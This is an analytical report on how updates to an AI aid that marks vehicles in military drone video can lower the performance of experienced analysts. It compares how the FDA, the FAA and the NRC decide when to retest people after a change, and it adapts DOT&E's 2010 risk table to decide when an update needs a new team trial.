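Whether the update was worth making then depends on how long the analyst's old habits last. While they last, the team does 2.0 points worse than with the old model, and afterwards it does 0.6 points better. With monthly releases, an analyst who switched to the right habits all at once would have to do so within seven days for the gains to offset the losses before the next release. If she improved steadily, she would have about two weeks to finish. With a release every six days, a sudden switch would have to come within a day and a half.

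### When the assumptions fail

The example makes the strong assumption that the analyst knows exactly which 100 cases to check. If she instead recognises only a share *k* of the old model's errors and accepts the rest, the team gets 900 + 80*k* of 1,000 cases right just before the update and 930 + 30*k* just after. The update immediately lowers the team's accuracy only if *k* is above 60%. An analyst who accepts every output is as accurate as the model, so her accuracy rises immediately from 90% to 93%.

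The update does the most harm to experienced analysts who know the old model well, and it may well help new ones. A program that tests the new version only on newly trained analysts could therefore find a clear improvement and miss the decline in performance among analysts already using the aid.

The example also assumes that she never catches an error in a mark she accepts at a glance. If she caught half of the 20 new errors, the team would score 97.0% just after the update. If she caught all of them, it would score 98.0%, the same as before the update. For the team to score higher than that right away, the new model's correct marks would also have to help her in the cases she judges herself. Those marks could add at most ten correct answers, or one point.

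A more skilled analyst would not prevent the loss. If she got 95% of her own judgements right instead of 80%, the team's accuracy would still fall by two points, from 99.5% to 97.5%. The eventual gain would be only 0.15 points instead of 0.6, because she was already correcting most of the errors that the update fixes.

The figures also give every error equal weight. If the 20 new errors mark civilian buses as troop carriers and the 50 fixed ones involved trailers, an average score will not show what has gone wrong.

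### How quickly people adjust

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses three experiments in which 240 students classified ships on a display with an automated aid, a task fairly close to military work. After every ship, they saw the right answer and estimated how likely the aid was to be right next time. In most conditions the aid's reliability shifted without warning, in one case from 95% to 55%.

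On average, the estimates followed the changes late and never fully caught up. In the model that fitted best overall, people keep two running estimates, each of which moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest result. The slow one typically moves 1% to 4% of the way each time. At 3%, it takes 23 ships to close half the gap. People use the fast one only when the two differ by a large margin, typically about 30 percentage points. If this model is right, people will be slow to notice the modest changes that most updates bring.

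Some students did not seem to learn at all. Among those whose data clearly favoured one model, a model without learning fitted best for 7% to 47%, depending on the condition. The 47% figure came from a condition in which the aid's reliability dropped from 90% to 70% and later recovered.

Strickland and colleagues measured how often people thought the aid was right, but not where they thought it went wrong. In the 1,000-case example, the new model is right more often, so an analyst who tracked only its overall reliability would come to trust it more, including on the 20 cases where it now fails.

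Those students also learned the right answer each time, which most analysts do not. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a language model and could then change their answers. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a model with a good record 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they followed the model that was always wrong no less often. The study did not involve an update and included only five conversations per participant, but an analyst who never hears what happened to the vehicles in her report is in much the same position as the group without feedback.

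Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, changed an AI's explanations between two phases of a task but gave participants in every condition the same recommendations. People noticed the change, but it had no reliable effect on how often they took the advice, although those with some knowledge of the subject did report changes in trust. This suggests that changed explanations alone are a weak reason for a new team trial. The study did not test how people cope when the recommendations themselves are wrong in new situations.

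A more reliable aid does not necessarily make people careless. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants with a highly reliable aid accepted more correct advice and decided faster than with a less reliable one, and they rejected wrong advice just as often. The harm in the 1,000-case example comes from a change in which cases the model gets wrong, not from higher accuracy itself.

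There is good evidence that a team temporarily performs worse after an incompatible update, but the size and duration of this loss in a military unit are unknown. The participants studied were mostly students and online workers in short sessions. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found that "almost nothing" measures whether people and AI systems that adapt to each other get better results over time.

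### A changed alert rate

An update can also harm the team by changing how many alerts the analyst has to deal with. Suppose engineers lower the drone aid's alert threshold, and the share of vehicles it marks rises from 90% to 93%. Every vehicle the old setting marked still gets a box, so a compatibility score calculated on vehicles alone would be 100%. That score would not count the new errors, which are all boxes around tractors and sheds.

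Suppose the analyst spends a minute on each box, and the update raises the number of boxes from 40 an hour to 55. Her time for searching the rest of the video falls from 20 minutes an hour to five. If she then finds 10% of the unmarked vehicles instead of 30%, and the extra false boxes make her accept 87% of correct boxes instead of 90%, the share of vehicles the pair reports falls from 84% to 81.6%. If she finds only 10% of the unmarked vehicles, the pair does worse than before whenever she accepts less than about 89.6% of correct boxes.

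A breast-screening study provides real figures for such a shift. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a commercial AI on the same 117,709 examinations. The newer version was more accurate overall and gave its top risk score to slightly more examinations, 10.7% instead of 10.1%. But among the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled for what proved to be false alarms, the number with the top score rose by about a quarter, from 774 to 963.

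The same data shows how totals can hide new errors. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the old version gave 642 the top score and the new one gave it to 689, but 11 of the original 642 lost it. For cancers found between screenings, the totals were almost the same, at 90 and 89, but 24 of the original 90 lost the top score and 23 others gained it. If the top score is treated as the right answer, backward compatibility was 98.3% for the first group and 73.3% for the second. Larsen and colleagues compared only the scores, so the study can't show how radiologists would have responded to the change.

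### Scores that change their meaning

Many aids display a confidence score, and operators learn from experience how reliable it is. Suppose the analyst has found that boxes with a score above 80 are right 97 times out of 100, so she accepts them without a second look. After retraining, such boxes are right only 90 times out of 100, so she now accepts ten errors in every hundred instead of three. The model could still be more accurate overall if it has improved on boxes with lower scores.

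The breast-screening AI had a shift of this kind at the low end of its scale. One of the 5,930 women with a score of 2 from the old version developed cancer between screenings, compared with 14 of the 10,684 with that score from the new version, a rate nearly eight times as high. These numbers are small, and the risk was low with both versions. Radiologists had found cancer in 5.4% of the examinations with the old version's top score and 5.5% of those with the new one's, so a check of the top scores alone would have missed the shift.

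### Two versions at once

Analysts may also have to work with two versions in the same week, for example if one aircraft has the update and another doesn't. In the 1,000-case example, an analyst who has learned both models and can see which one is running scores 98.0% with the old one and 98.6% with the new one, or 98.3% overall if she divides her time equally. Without a version label, her safest option is to check the 120 cases where either model fails. She then scores 97.6% with either model and has more cases to judge. If she keeps her habits from the old model, she averages 97.0%.

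None of the studies described here tested people who switch between versions. The closest evidence comes from *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), in which 300 participants judged an AI's labels for familiar shapes or animals and for obscure ones they couldn't check. When the AI had just been right about a familiar item, the odds that a participant would agree with it on the next obscure one were about 1.6 times as high. Participants used the AI's accuracy on familiar items to judge whether to trust it on obscure ones. An analyst who switches between versions might do something similar and trust one model more after the other has performed well.

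This complicates common advice about commercial chatbots. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, recommends keeping established models available during transitions where possible. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which examines a campaign by chatbot users to keep a model, gives a reason: the same replacement can help some people and disrupt the working habits of others, a difference that an average hides. A military program might keep the old version for the same reason, but it should then make sure each analyst uses only one version in a given period, or at least that the screen clearly shows which one is running.

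### Do release notes help?

The easiest remedy is to tell operators about the update, but a vague message may be worse than none. In an experiment by Pareek and colleagues, a simulated AI performed well, then badly, then well again. Before the last phase, some participants read that the AI's model had been updated. Their trust ended up higher than before the errors, and about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of participants who read no message, although the AI was equally accurate for both groups.

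Some extra trust made sense in that experiment because the AI really had improved, but extra trust would do harm in the 1,000-case example. Suppose the analyst reads that the new model is 93% accurate and starts accepting half of the 100 marks that she used to check. The team's score just after the update would fall to 94.5%, compared with 96.0% if nobody had told her anything.

A note stating how good the AI is can still be useful. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants guessed whether people in transcripts were lying and could then switch to an AI's guess. They relied equally on good and poor AI advisors when they had no information about quality, but relied less on the poor and middling ones when they did. Such a note would help most after an update that made the model worse overall. It would not help an analyst find 20 new errors in a model that has improved.

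To recover most of the loss, the release note has to describe where the errors are, using categories the analyst can recognise on the screen, such as wrecks on open ground. If the note led her to check all 20 cases of the new kinds as well as her usual 100, the team would score 97.6% straight away. If the new errors have nothing visible in common, no release note can help her find them.

### Retraining the operators

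Showing people the right examples seems to work better than telling them something has changed. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked 280 people to correct an AI agent in a simple grid game and then judge whether the updated agent was better. Some saw the old and new agents side by side on the board where they had given their corrections. Others saw them on a board chosen to maximize the difference in scores.

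When the update had made the agent worse across a range of boards, 72.7% of people who saw the high-contrast board judged the change correctly, against 42.0% of those who saw the familiar one. The second group did worse than chance, which the researchers attributed to a tendency to assume that an update is an improvement. However, people who saw the familiar board were better at recognising real improvements on that board.

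The participants were not experts, and the game was much simpler than drone video, but the method would be easy to copy. In the 1,000-case example, the two models differ on 70 cases, and 20 of those are new errors. An analyst who trained on those 70 cases, and saw the right answer after each one, would see as many new errors as in 1,000 ordinary cases. She would also see the 50 cases that she no longer needs to check. The trainers should tell her how they picked the cases and mix in some ordinary ones, so that she doesn't learn to expect the new model to be wrong nearly a third of the time.

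### Displayed confidence

A confidence score could in principle warn the analyst about new errors without training. If the new model gave low scores to half of its 20 new errors, and she checked those ten as well, the team would score 96.8% just after the update instead of 96.0%. The score would not warn her about the other ten, which the model makes with high confidence and which she is most likely to accept.

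The warning also depends on a given score meaning the same thing after the update, and the breast-screening figures show that it may not. Engineers can reduce the problem by using labelled footage to rescale the new model's scores, so that a box with a score of 80 is right as often as it was before. They should check this across the whole scale and separately for each type of terrain, because the overall average can stay the same even when the scores have shifted in the desert or on farmland.

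## How medicine, aviation and nuclear power decide when to retest people

A model update can change an analyst's work without changing how her screen looks, and no US defence rule specifies when such an update requires a new team trial. Three civil regulators have dealt with similar problems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which changes to a medical device need its review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training and testing pilots need for a modified aircraft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews changes to what operators must do in a reactor's control room. The FDA's procedure suits frequent model updates best, but it is the weakest on testing people. The FAA and the NRC test people more thoroughly, but at a pace suited to aircraft and power stations.

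### Medicine: approval before the update exists

The maker of a medical device normally has to go back to the FDA before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a model that the maker retrains every few months, that would mean a steady stream of submissions. Since 2022 the law has let makers get future changes approved in advance, through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency first issued in final form in December 2024. The FDA's 2024 edition sets out the procedure in detail:

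1. The maker lists a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patient.
2. For each change, it writes down how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users. The tests have pass marks.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the two sides cannot fix a problem with the plan, the maker can withdraw it and the FDA can still authorise the device.
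5. When an update is ready, the maker checks that it is on the list and runs the tests. If the update passes, the maker releases it without a new submission. If it fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the update stays unreleased.

The FDA wants device makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose the drone aid marks 90% of vehicles, and the program lets each monthly release do up to one percentage point worse than the one before. After six releases, the aid could be down to 84% without failing a test. If each release must also stay within one point of the last-trialled version, the aid cannot fall below 89%. The comparison with the previous month's version is still necessary because the analyst's habits come from using that version.

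One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it catches nearly as many real emergencies as the original, within a margin set beforehand. The maker can send a version that meets both conditions straight to hospitals, with new labelling and a notice to users. In a variant, the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, and the maker wants to advertise this. The plan contains no tests for predictions, so the maker needs a new submission.

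### Changes outside the plan

A plan cannot allow changes to what the device is for, and it can seldom allow changes to which patients or conditions the device covers. In the FDA's examples, software for examining skin lesions needs a new submission if the maker adds a heat-sensing camera that the plan did not mention, or offers the software to patients instead of doctors. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

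A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the maker carries it out differently. In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer). That difference alone requires a new submission. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the August 2025 edition sets the same two conditions: the change must be on the list, and the maker must follow the protocol exactly.

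The rule about reference standards would be useful for the drone aid. People label the vehicles in its test footage by hand, and those labels serve as the right answers. If a new contractor starts labelling half-hidden vehicles that the old one ignored, the score of a version tested against the new labels is not comparable with that of a version tested against the old ones, even though the footage is the same.

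### When the FDA expects new tests with users

The FDA's guidance sets no threshold for a new study with users. The agency asks makers to consider whether tests on stored data are enough, or whether someone has to use the device before its performance or a clinical risk can be judged. It also asks how they will address usability. For software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the usual test with people is a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same images with and without the software. A maker could include a reader study in its plan, but the FDA may accept a plan without one.

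None of the FDA's six examples describes a new study of users, although the ventilator maker checks its model against patients' outcomes. In the alarm example, nobody tests whether nurses respond differently once false alarms become rarer. They might well respond faster, but new errors could also surprise them. New studies are probably most likely when a change adds new users or a new kind of output, and many of those changes fall outside a plan anyway.

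A military program that copied the FDA's approach unchanged would have the same gap. The program could close much of that gap by adding, for each planned update, a limit on new errors and the result that would trigger a short team test.

Most makers of AI devices did not use the plans between 2023 and 2025, according to a research letter in JAMA Health Forum described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The letter called this a "missed opportunity". Because the plans are voluntary, the finding suggests that the prospect of saving time later may not be enough to get a military program to write its triggers early.

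The FDA also hasn't settled how to handle generative models. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it asked how it should evaluate generative-AI medical devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). A military program with a generative model therefore can't borrow a finished procedure from medicine to fill the gap in the Pentagon's AI testing manual.

### Aviation: five levels of difference

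A pilot who moves from one version of an airliner to another may need either just a bulletin or a full simulator course. In the United States, a group of FAA staff called a Flight Standardization Board decides which. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) describes the procedure.

The manufacturer chooses a base aircraft that pilots already fly and compares the new one with it. It lists each difference in a table and notes whether the difference affects how the aircraft flies or what the pilot has to do. It then proposes one of five levels for training and one for checking, and the board decides whether the proposal is justified.

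| Level | Minimum training | Check after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reading, such as a bulletin or a revised manual page | None until the next regular check |
| B | A lecture, video or computer course | A check on the task or system |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces the system | A check on particular systems or manoeuvres, using such a device |
| D | Practice on a device that can fly manoeuvres in real time | A partial proficiency check covering the differences |
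| E | A full flight simulator or the aircraft itself | Normally a full proficiency check |

Level E can also mean that pilots need a separate type rating, the entry on a licence that permits them to fly that type.

If the manufacturer proposes Level A or B, the board can test the claim with pilots who are current on the base aircraft and have had no training on the new one. The pilots take a flight check in the base aircraft, to establish how well they normally fly, and then one in the new aircraft. If they fail, the board generally compares how the two aircraft handle, again without training the pilots first. Failing that test leads to Level E. If the pilots pass, the board tests the manufacturer's proposed training, ending with flights that include realistic weather, routes and air traffic control.

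The board can rely on analysis instead of a flight test for a new maximum weight or a minor electronics upgrade, if the aircraft handles as before and the pilot's procedures do not change significantly.

Changes to the cockpit alone can justify a high level. In a Federal Register notice, the FAA (2007) gave the example of the Boeing 767-400, whose displays and switch positions put it at Level D relative to the 767-200.

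Two details of this procedure would suit military AI particularly well. First, it uses experienced pilots with no preparation, and new errors do the most harm to analysts who know the old model well. Second, when a change alters procedures slightly or not at all, Level A lets pilots just read about it only if safety would not suffer when they skip or forget the information. By that standard, a release note would be enough for a new menu colour on the drone aid, but not for a model that has started marking wrecks as working tanks.

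### How the 737 MAX passed as a small change

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The company wanted pilots to need no more than Level B training, so that its customers would not have to send them to a simulator.

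Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre. It later let the software act at low speeds as well and move the stabiliser further. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about this expansion. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him. The FAA set the training at Level B and removed MCAS from the board's report. Airlines' manuals and courses for the new aircraft did not explain MCAS.

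On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA's procedure could not correct the error because it relied on the manufacturer's account of what had changed. The board could not set training or write a test scenario for a difference it did not know about. Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if the stabiliser moved unexpectedly, but the National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that those simulator tests had left out the other warnings a failed sensor would set off. The pilots in the simulator therefore had an easier problem to diagnose than the crews of the two flights.

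Timing also mattered, because a change that is small when the manufacturer first describes it can grow before the product is finished. A military program faces the same risk if a vendor describes an update as "routine retraining" at the start of the month, then lowers the alert threshold a week before release. The classification should therefore apply to the exact version that analysts will receive, and any later change should prompt a new classification.

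In November 2020 the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again. It has since changed who takes part in its evaluations of pilot training. Before the grounding, the airline pilots on the evaluation boards came mostly from US carriers and did not necessarily have a range of skill levels, according to Aviation Week's *New FAA Policy Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reported that a December 2021 policy added pilots from foreign airlines. The 2025 procedure calls for varying levels of experience on larger airliners.

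The FAA now also asks manufacturers for any data behind a judgement that a design feature has no effect on pilots. It tells them to choose a base aircraft that shows both the largest differences and the total change over the design's life. The previous edition, the FAA's *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2013), was in force when the board assessed the Boeing 737 MAX. The new requirements make it harder for a manufacturer to hide that it has understated a change, although the board still depends heavily on what the manufacturer tells it.

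Military programs can depend less on the vendor's description of an update. Testers who have both versions of the drone aid's model can run them on the same footage overnight and list every shape where the outputs differ. If the footage contained relevant cases, the comparison would reveal a lower threshold or a new confusion between wrecks and tanks, however the vendor had described the update.

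### Nuclear power: what happens if the operator fails?

In nuclear power, the company that runs the reactor is the first to judge whether a change needs approval. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, lets it change the plant or its procedures without prior approval unless the change meets any of eight criteria, such as causing a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety report covers. If the change meets one, the company must apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence amendment.

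When such a change affects what operators have to do, NRC staff can use a guide called NUREG-1764 to decide how closely to review it. They consider how much the whole change adds to the plant's risk, and how much the risk would rise if operators failed at the affected action. They also consider factors that the risk estimates may not reflect, such as time pressure and unfamiliar tasks. Staff give the most important actions a detailed human-factors review and the middle group a shorter one. For the least important, they do little more than check that the actions belong in that group.

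The second calculation can be written simply. Suppose *c* is the yearly risk of core damage from everything else, *s* is how often a situation arises in which damage follows unless the operators act, and *p* is the chance that they fail. The total risk is then:

*c* + *p* × *s*

If, for illustration, *c* is 9 in a million, *s* is 100 in a million and *p* is 1%, the total is 10 in a million, and the operators' possible failure accounts for a tenth of it. If they always failed, the total would be 109 in a million, almost eleven times as high. The plant depends heavily on this action, so a change to it deserves a close review even if the expected increase in risk is small.

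Increasing a reactor's power leaves more heat to remove after a shutdown, so operators may have less time to act. Suppose they used to have 20 minutes to start a backup pump by hand and now have 14, with the same control panel and written procedure. If the slowest of six crews in a simulator needs 12 minutes, the margin has shrunk from eight minutes to two. The reviewers would then have to judge whether two minutes is enough if something else also goes wrong.

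For a new control room or a major redesign, the NRC expects a fuller test called integrated system validation, described in its guide NUREG-0711. Licensed operators work through normal operation and emergencies in a realistic simulator, which makes the test a trial of the human-machine team. The evaluators set the pass criteria beforehand and measure how the plant behaves, how well the crew performs its tasks and understands the situation, and how heavy its workload is. Members of the design team and people who took part in earlier evaluations should not serve as test operators.

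NuScale, a US reactor company, went through such tests for a control room that runs up to twelve small reactors. It first planned for at least six licensed operators per shift. When it wanted to reduce the number to three, it tested smaller crews in its simulator, and the NRC accepted the new staffing plan in 2021. Tests of the equipment alone would have missed the effect of the smaller crew.

### Who classifies the change, and what happens if they are wrong

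| | Medicine | Aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the change | The maker, using a plan that the FDA has approved | The FAA's board, from the manufacturer's proposal | The plant's owner at first, then the NRC if the change needs approval |
| What is fixed in advance | Permitted changes, test methods and pass marks | The sequence of tests, the pilots' qualifications and the criteria for passing | The eight criteria for seeking approval and, for validation, the scenarios and pass criteria |
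| What happens after a misclassification | The maker probably needs a new submission, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction | A failed test raises the level, but an unlisted difference may appear only in service | Inspectors can cite the owner for a violation, and the change then needs approval or reversal |

All three systems leave much of the work of assessing a change to the company, which knows the product best but has an interest in calling the change small. The FDA limits the effect of that interest by approving the rules before either side knows how a particular update will turn out, so a maker with a finished model and a release date can't switch to an easier test. A military program manager who writes the retesting triggers before the first update gets part of the same benefit, but only if someone else has to agree before the manager can relax them.

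Of the three fields, aviation has the best way to correct a wrong estimate, provided the difference is on the list. A manufacturer that proposes Level B and fails the test moves on to harder tests. A military program could likewise start with a short team test and move to a full team trial if the analysts do badly. This would be cheaper than running a full trial for every update and safer than relying on a manager's first estimate.

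Of the three approaches, only the nuclear one starts with an assessment of how much depends on the person. That would help a military program with many AI aids and few testers, because it could save its trained crews for testing the aids whose failures matter most. The military would need to set its own risk levels, since it has no measure as convenient as the yearly risk of core damage.

### What does not carry over to the military

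Unlike a tumour, an enemy may change its appearance in response to a software update. In the 1,000-case example, the update's 20 new errors make up 2% of cases and initially lower the team's score by two points. Suppose all 20 are wrecks on open ground that the new model marks as working tanks, and the enemy finds out and puts more wrecks there. If such cases rise to 10% of the total and the mix of the others stays the same, the team scores 88.2% just after the update, ten points lower than the 98.2% it scores with the old model. A limit on the average number of new errors may therefore be adequate for a medical device, but it is too weak for a military aid. The program also needs to consider how easily an enemy could deliberately cause each kind of error.

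Outcome data is also scarcer for the drone aid. A biopsy can show whether a scan really contained a cancer, and investigators can recover an aircraft's flight recorders, but the analyst may never learn whether a marked vehicle was a missile launcher or a farm trailer. Regulators back up their tests of medical AI by monitoring it after release, which is much less dependable for the drone aid. Nuclear power is the closer comparison, because serious accidents are too rare to show whether a crew can cope, so regulators test crews in simulators. A military program could do the same with staged footage in which the testers know where every vehicle is.

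The FDA also recommends that public documents summarise a device's planned changes, test methods and performance requirements. If the military published the same details, an enemy could learn which updates get little testing and what kinds of error they might contain. But the program still has to give the full list of changes to independent testers with the right clearances. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after the officials who set pilot training did so without knowing about a change to the flight control software.

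In war, a program may also have to release an update that nobody planned for. The maker of a medical device can usually leave the old version in use while the FDA reviews a change, but if an enemy fields a vehicle that the drone aid cannot recognise, the old version may already be failing. The program could add an urgent category to its plan, stating who may approve such a release, which units may use it and how soon a test with analysts must follow. It should also set an expiry date for the approval, so that an untested model does not stay in service after the emergency.

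## Deciding whether an update needs a new team trial

In 2010, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, published a table that testers could use to look up how much testing a new piece of software needed. The office cancelled the table in 2024 without replacing it. It is still the best starting point for a program that has to write its own rules, although it was meant for business software and needs some additions for AI.

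For each update to the drone aid, the program can decide in five steps:

1. Describe the change, in the exact version that analysts will receive.
2. Compare that version with the last-trialled version on the same footage.
3. Rate how likely the update is to harm the team's work, and how badly the mission would suffer if it did.
4. Use the two ratings to choose the level of test.
5. Record who decided, on what evidence, and who disagreed.

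### Describing the change and comparing versions

The description should cover the training data, the alert threshold, the vehicle types the model can label, the display, the computer the model runs on, and the analyst's tasks. If an item has not changed, the program should write "no change" so that someone can be held to that statement.

Engineers compare the two models by running both overnight on the same labelled footage. They count the new errors by type and the boxes per hour in each kind of terrain, and check how often boxes with a given score are right. They then repeat this with the version now in use, because the analysts formed their current habits with it.

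To compare an update with the last-trialled model, the program has to keep a working copy of that model. Saved outputs are not enough, because the test footage changes. When the drones move to farmland, engineers will want to know how the trialled model would have done there. If a vendor runs the model on its own servers, the contract should require the vendor to keep the old version available.

### The 2010 guidelines

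J. Michael Gilmore, then the director of DOT&E, set out three levels of operational test in *Guidelines for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information and Business Systems* (2010).

| Level | What testers do | Who approves the test plan | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Rely mainly on data from developmental tests and other events, with some independent observation | The operational test agency | Patches, maintenance upgrades and minor enhancements |
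| II | Run an independent event with typical users in realistic conditions | The operational test agency | Modest, self-contained capabilities |
| III | Run a full, dedicated operational test | DOT&E | Significant or new capabilities |

For the drone aid, Level I might involve no analysts. Level II would be a short team test run by independent testers, and Level III would include a full team trial. Even at Level I, the test agency must write its own assessment and confirm that the program has a plan for recovering from failures.

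Testers choose the level by rating each risk's likelihood and impact on three-point scales. Likelihood is "negligible" if testers can reasonably assume the problem won't occur, "possible" if it is unlikely but they can't rule it out, and "likely" if it would not surprise them. Impact is "minimal" if the problem is only a nuisance. It is "moderate" if the problem degrades the mission and has no acceptable workaround, or if it would stop the mission but has a workaround. It is "severe" if the problem stops the mission and has no workaround.

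| Likelihood | Minimal impact | Moderate impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | II | III | III |
| Possible | I | II | III |
| Negligible | I | I | II |

If a new capability carries several risks, the highest level applies. Testers who are unsure of a likelihood should rate it high. Any change that the program cannot reverse needs Level II or III, regardless of its ratings. Gilmore was thinking of one-way data conversions, but the rule would also fit a replacement model if the vendor withdraws the old one on the same day. The guidelines also list questions for testers, including how much the system has changed in total since the last full operational test.

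On the impact scale, whether a serious fault counts as moderate or severe depends largely on whether users can work around it, and they can't work around a fault they haven't noticed. A clerk can pick up the phone when a database crashes, but an analyst who accepts a wrong box at a glance doesn't know that she needs to do anything. Testers should therefore assume that a new AI error has no workaround unless they have seen analysts catch it.

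### What came before and after

The 2010 guidelines replaced DOT&E's 2003 *Guidelines for Conducting Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) for Software-Intensive System Increments*, which had four levels of test and four-point scales. Under the 2003 version, testers were to give mission impact more weight than likelihood. A system's first main release always got a full test, which then served as the baseline for later releases, much as the last-trialled version does for the drone aid.

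The 2003 guidelines covered command and control systems but excluded software embedded in weapons. The 2010 guidelines excluded weapons and strategic and tactical command and control. In a footnote, Gilmore doubted that a risk-based approach would help much outside information and business systems, because failures in other systems can often kill people. A drone aid that feeds reports to troops would probably have fallen outside the guidelines, so a program that applies the table to such an aid is using it beyond its intended purpose.

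Testers could apply the guidelines to each release that falls within the guidelines' scope. DOT&E's *OT of Software Intensive Systems Example 3.0* is a sample test plan for a military logistics system called GCSS-J. In the plan, the Joint Interoperability Test Command (JITC) uses its own risk analysis to set the level of testing for each planned release.

In December 2024 the Department of Defense cancelled the guidelines and moved their subject into Manual 5000.96, which covers software embedded in any military system, including weapons. Manual 5000.96 keeps the idea of matching tests to risk, which it calls a "risk-based level of test assessment", but drops the levels, scales and table. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), known as Manual 5000.100, instead lists nine example factors, including the system's complexity,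 how involved users have been, how closely the test environment resembles operations and how sensitive the system is to failure. Manual 5000.100 does not explain how to use these factors to decide how much testing is needed, and its list omits the earlier question about cumulative change.

So the department extended risk-based testing to the systems for which Gilmore thought it least useful, while cancelling the guidelines that contained the only worked method. When asked for examples, DOT&E said in an undated set of answers, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, that it was writing a guidebook and looking for programs to try out the new policy. The Defense Acquisition University's guidance page for program staff, *Defense Business Systems (DBS)*, still refers readers to the cancelled guidelines. Programs can still use the table from those guidelines, but they can't cite it as a rule.

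### Four updates to the drone aid

Suppose the program is considering four updates. As in the earlier example, the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 shapes, and the analyst checks the other 100 herself and gets 80 right.

**Routine retraining.** Engineers add a month of footage from the same region. The new model gets nine of the 900 shapes wrong, so its backward compatibility is 99%. None of the nine is a weapon or a civilian bus. The aid draws 41 boxes an hour instead of 40. Engineers rate the likelihood of a serious problem as negligible. That rating is acceptable if someone has looked at all nine errors. Under a stricter standard, in which nobody can assume a retrained model is free of problems, the bottom row of the table would never apply.

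Suppose an update lowers the alert threshold, and the aid now draws 80 boxes an hour on the analyst's video. At a minute each, she would need 80 minutes to check an hour's boxes. To keep up, she would have to cut each check to 45 seconds and stop searching the rest of the video, so the update is likely to cause a problem.

An update might change only how the aid displays confidence, replacing a score from 0 to 100 beside each box with a green, amber or red box. The model is the same, so backward compatibility is 100% and tests on stored footage will show no difference. But the analyst may start accepting every green box, including some with scores she used to check.

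**A replacement model.** A new vendor's model has a backward compatibility of 90%, so it gets wrong 90 of the 900 shapes the old model got right. It also fixes 95 of the old model's 100 errors, which makes it slightly more accurate overall, at 90.5%. If the analyst keeps her old habits, the team's score drops from 98.0% to 89.0%. Once she has fully learned the new pattern of errors, the team scores 98.1%. A problem is likely, and the eventual gain of 0.1 percentage points may not justify adopting the model.

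| Update | Likelihood | Minimal impact | Moderate impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine retraining | Negligible | I | I | II |
| Lower threshold, twice the alerts | Likely | II | III | III |
| New confidence display | Possible | I | II | III |
| Replacement model, 90% compatible | Likely | II | III | III |

The lower threshold needs as much testing as the replacement model, although engineers changed only one number. That seems right, because the change affects every hour of the analyst's work. Instead of paying for a full trial, the program can choose a threshold that produces fewer boxes and rate the update again.

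The impact rating depends on how the military uses the analyst's reports. If the reports help someone update a map that another team will check, a missed vehicle is a nuisance. If the reports are the only warning a convoy gets of missile launchers on its route, the impact is severe. The same update can therefore need Level I in one unit and Level II in another.

### A test with users every month?

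For the convoy, even routine retraining needs Level II, an independent event with users. With monthly releases, that means twelve events a year for updates that engineers expect to be harmless.

A good argument for this is that engineers rated the likelihood as negligible without seeing an analyst use the new model, and people may die if they are wrong. The 2003 guidelines were at least as strict. They called for testing with real operators whenever a failure could injure people or cause serious damage, even if it was very unlikely.

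The 2010 guidelines set no minimum size for a Level II event, so smaller tests could address the usual objection about cost. If four analysts each spent four hours a month on a test, the total would be 192 hours a year, the same as for the single full trial described earlier. The testers would need new footage each time, which may be harder to find than analysts.

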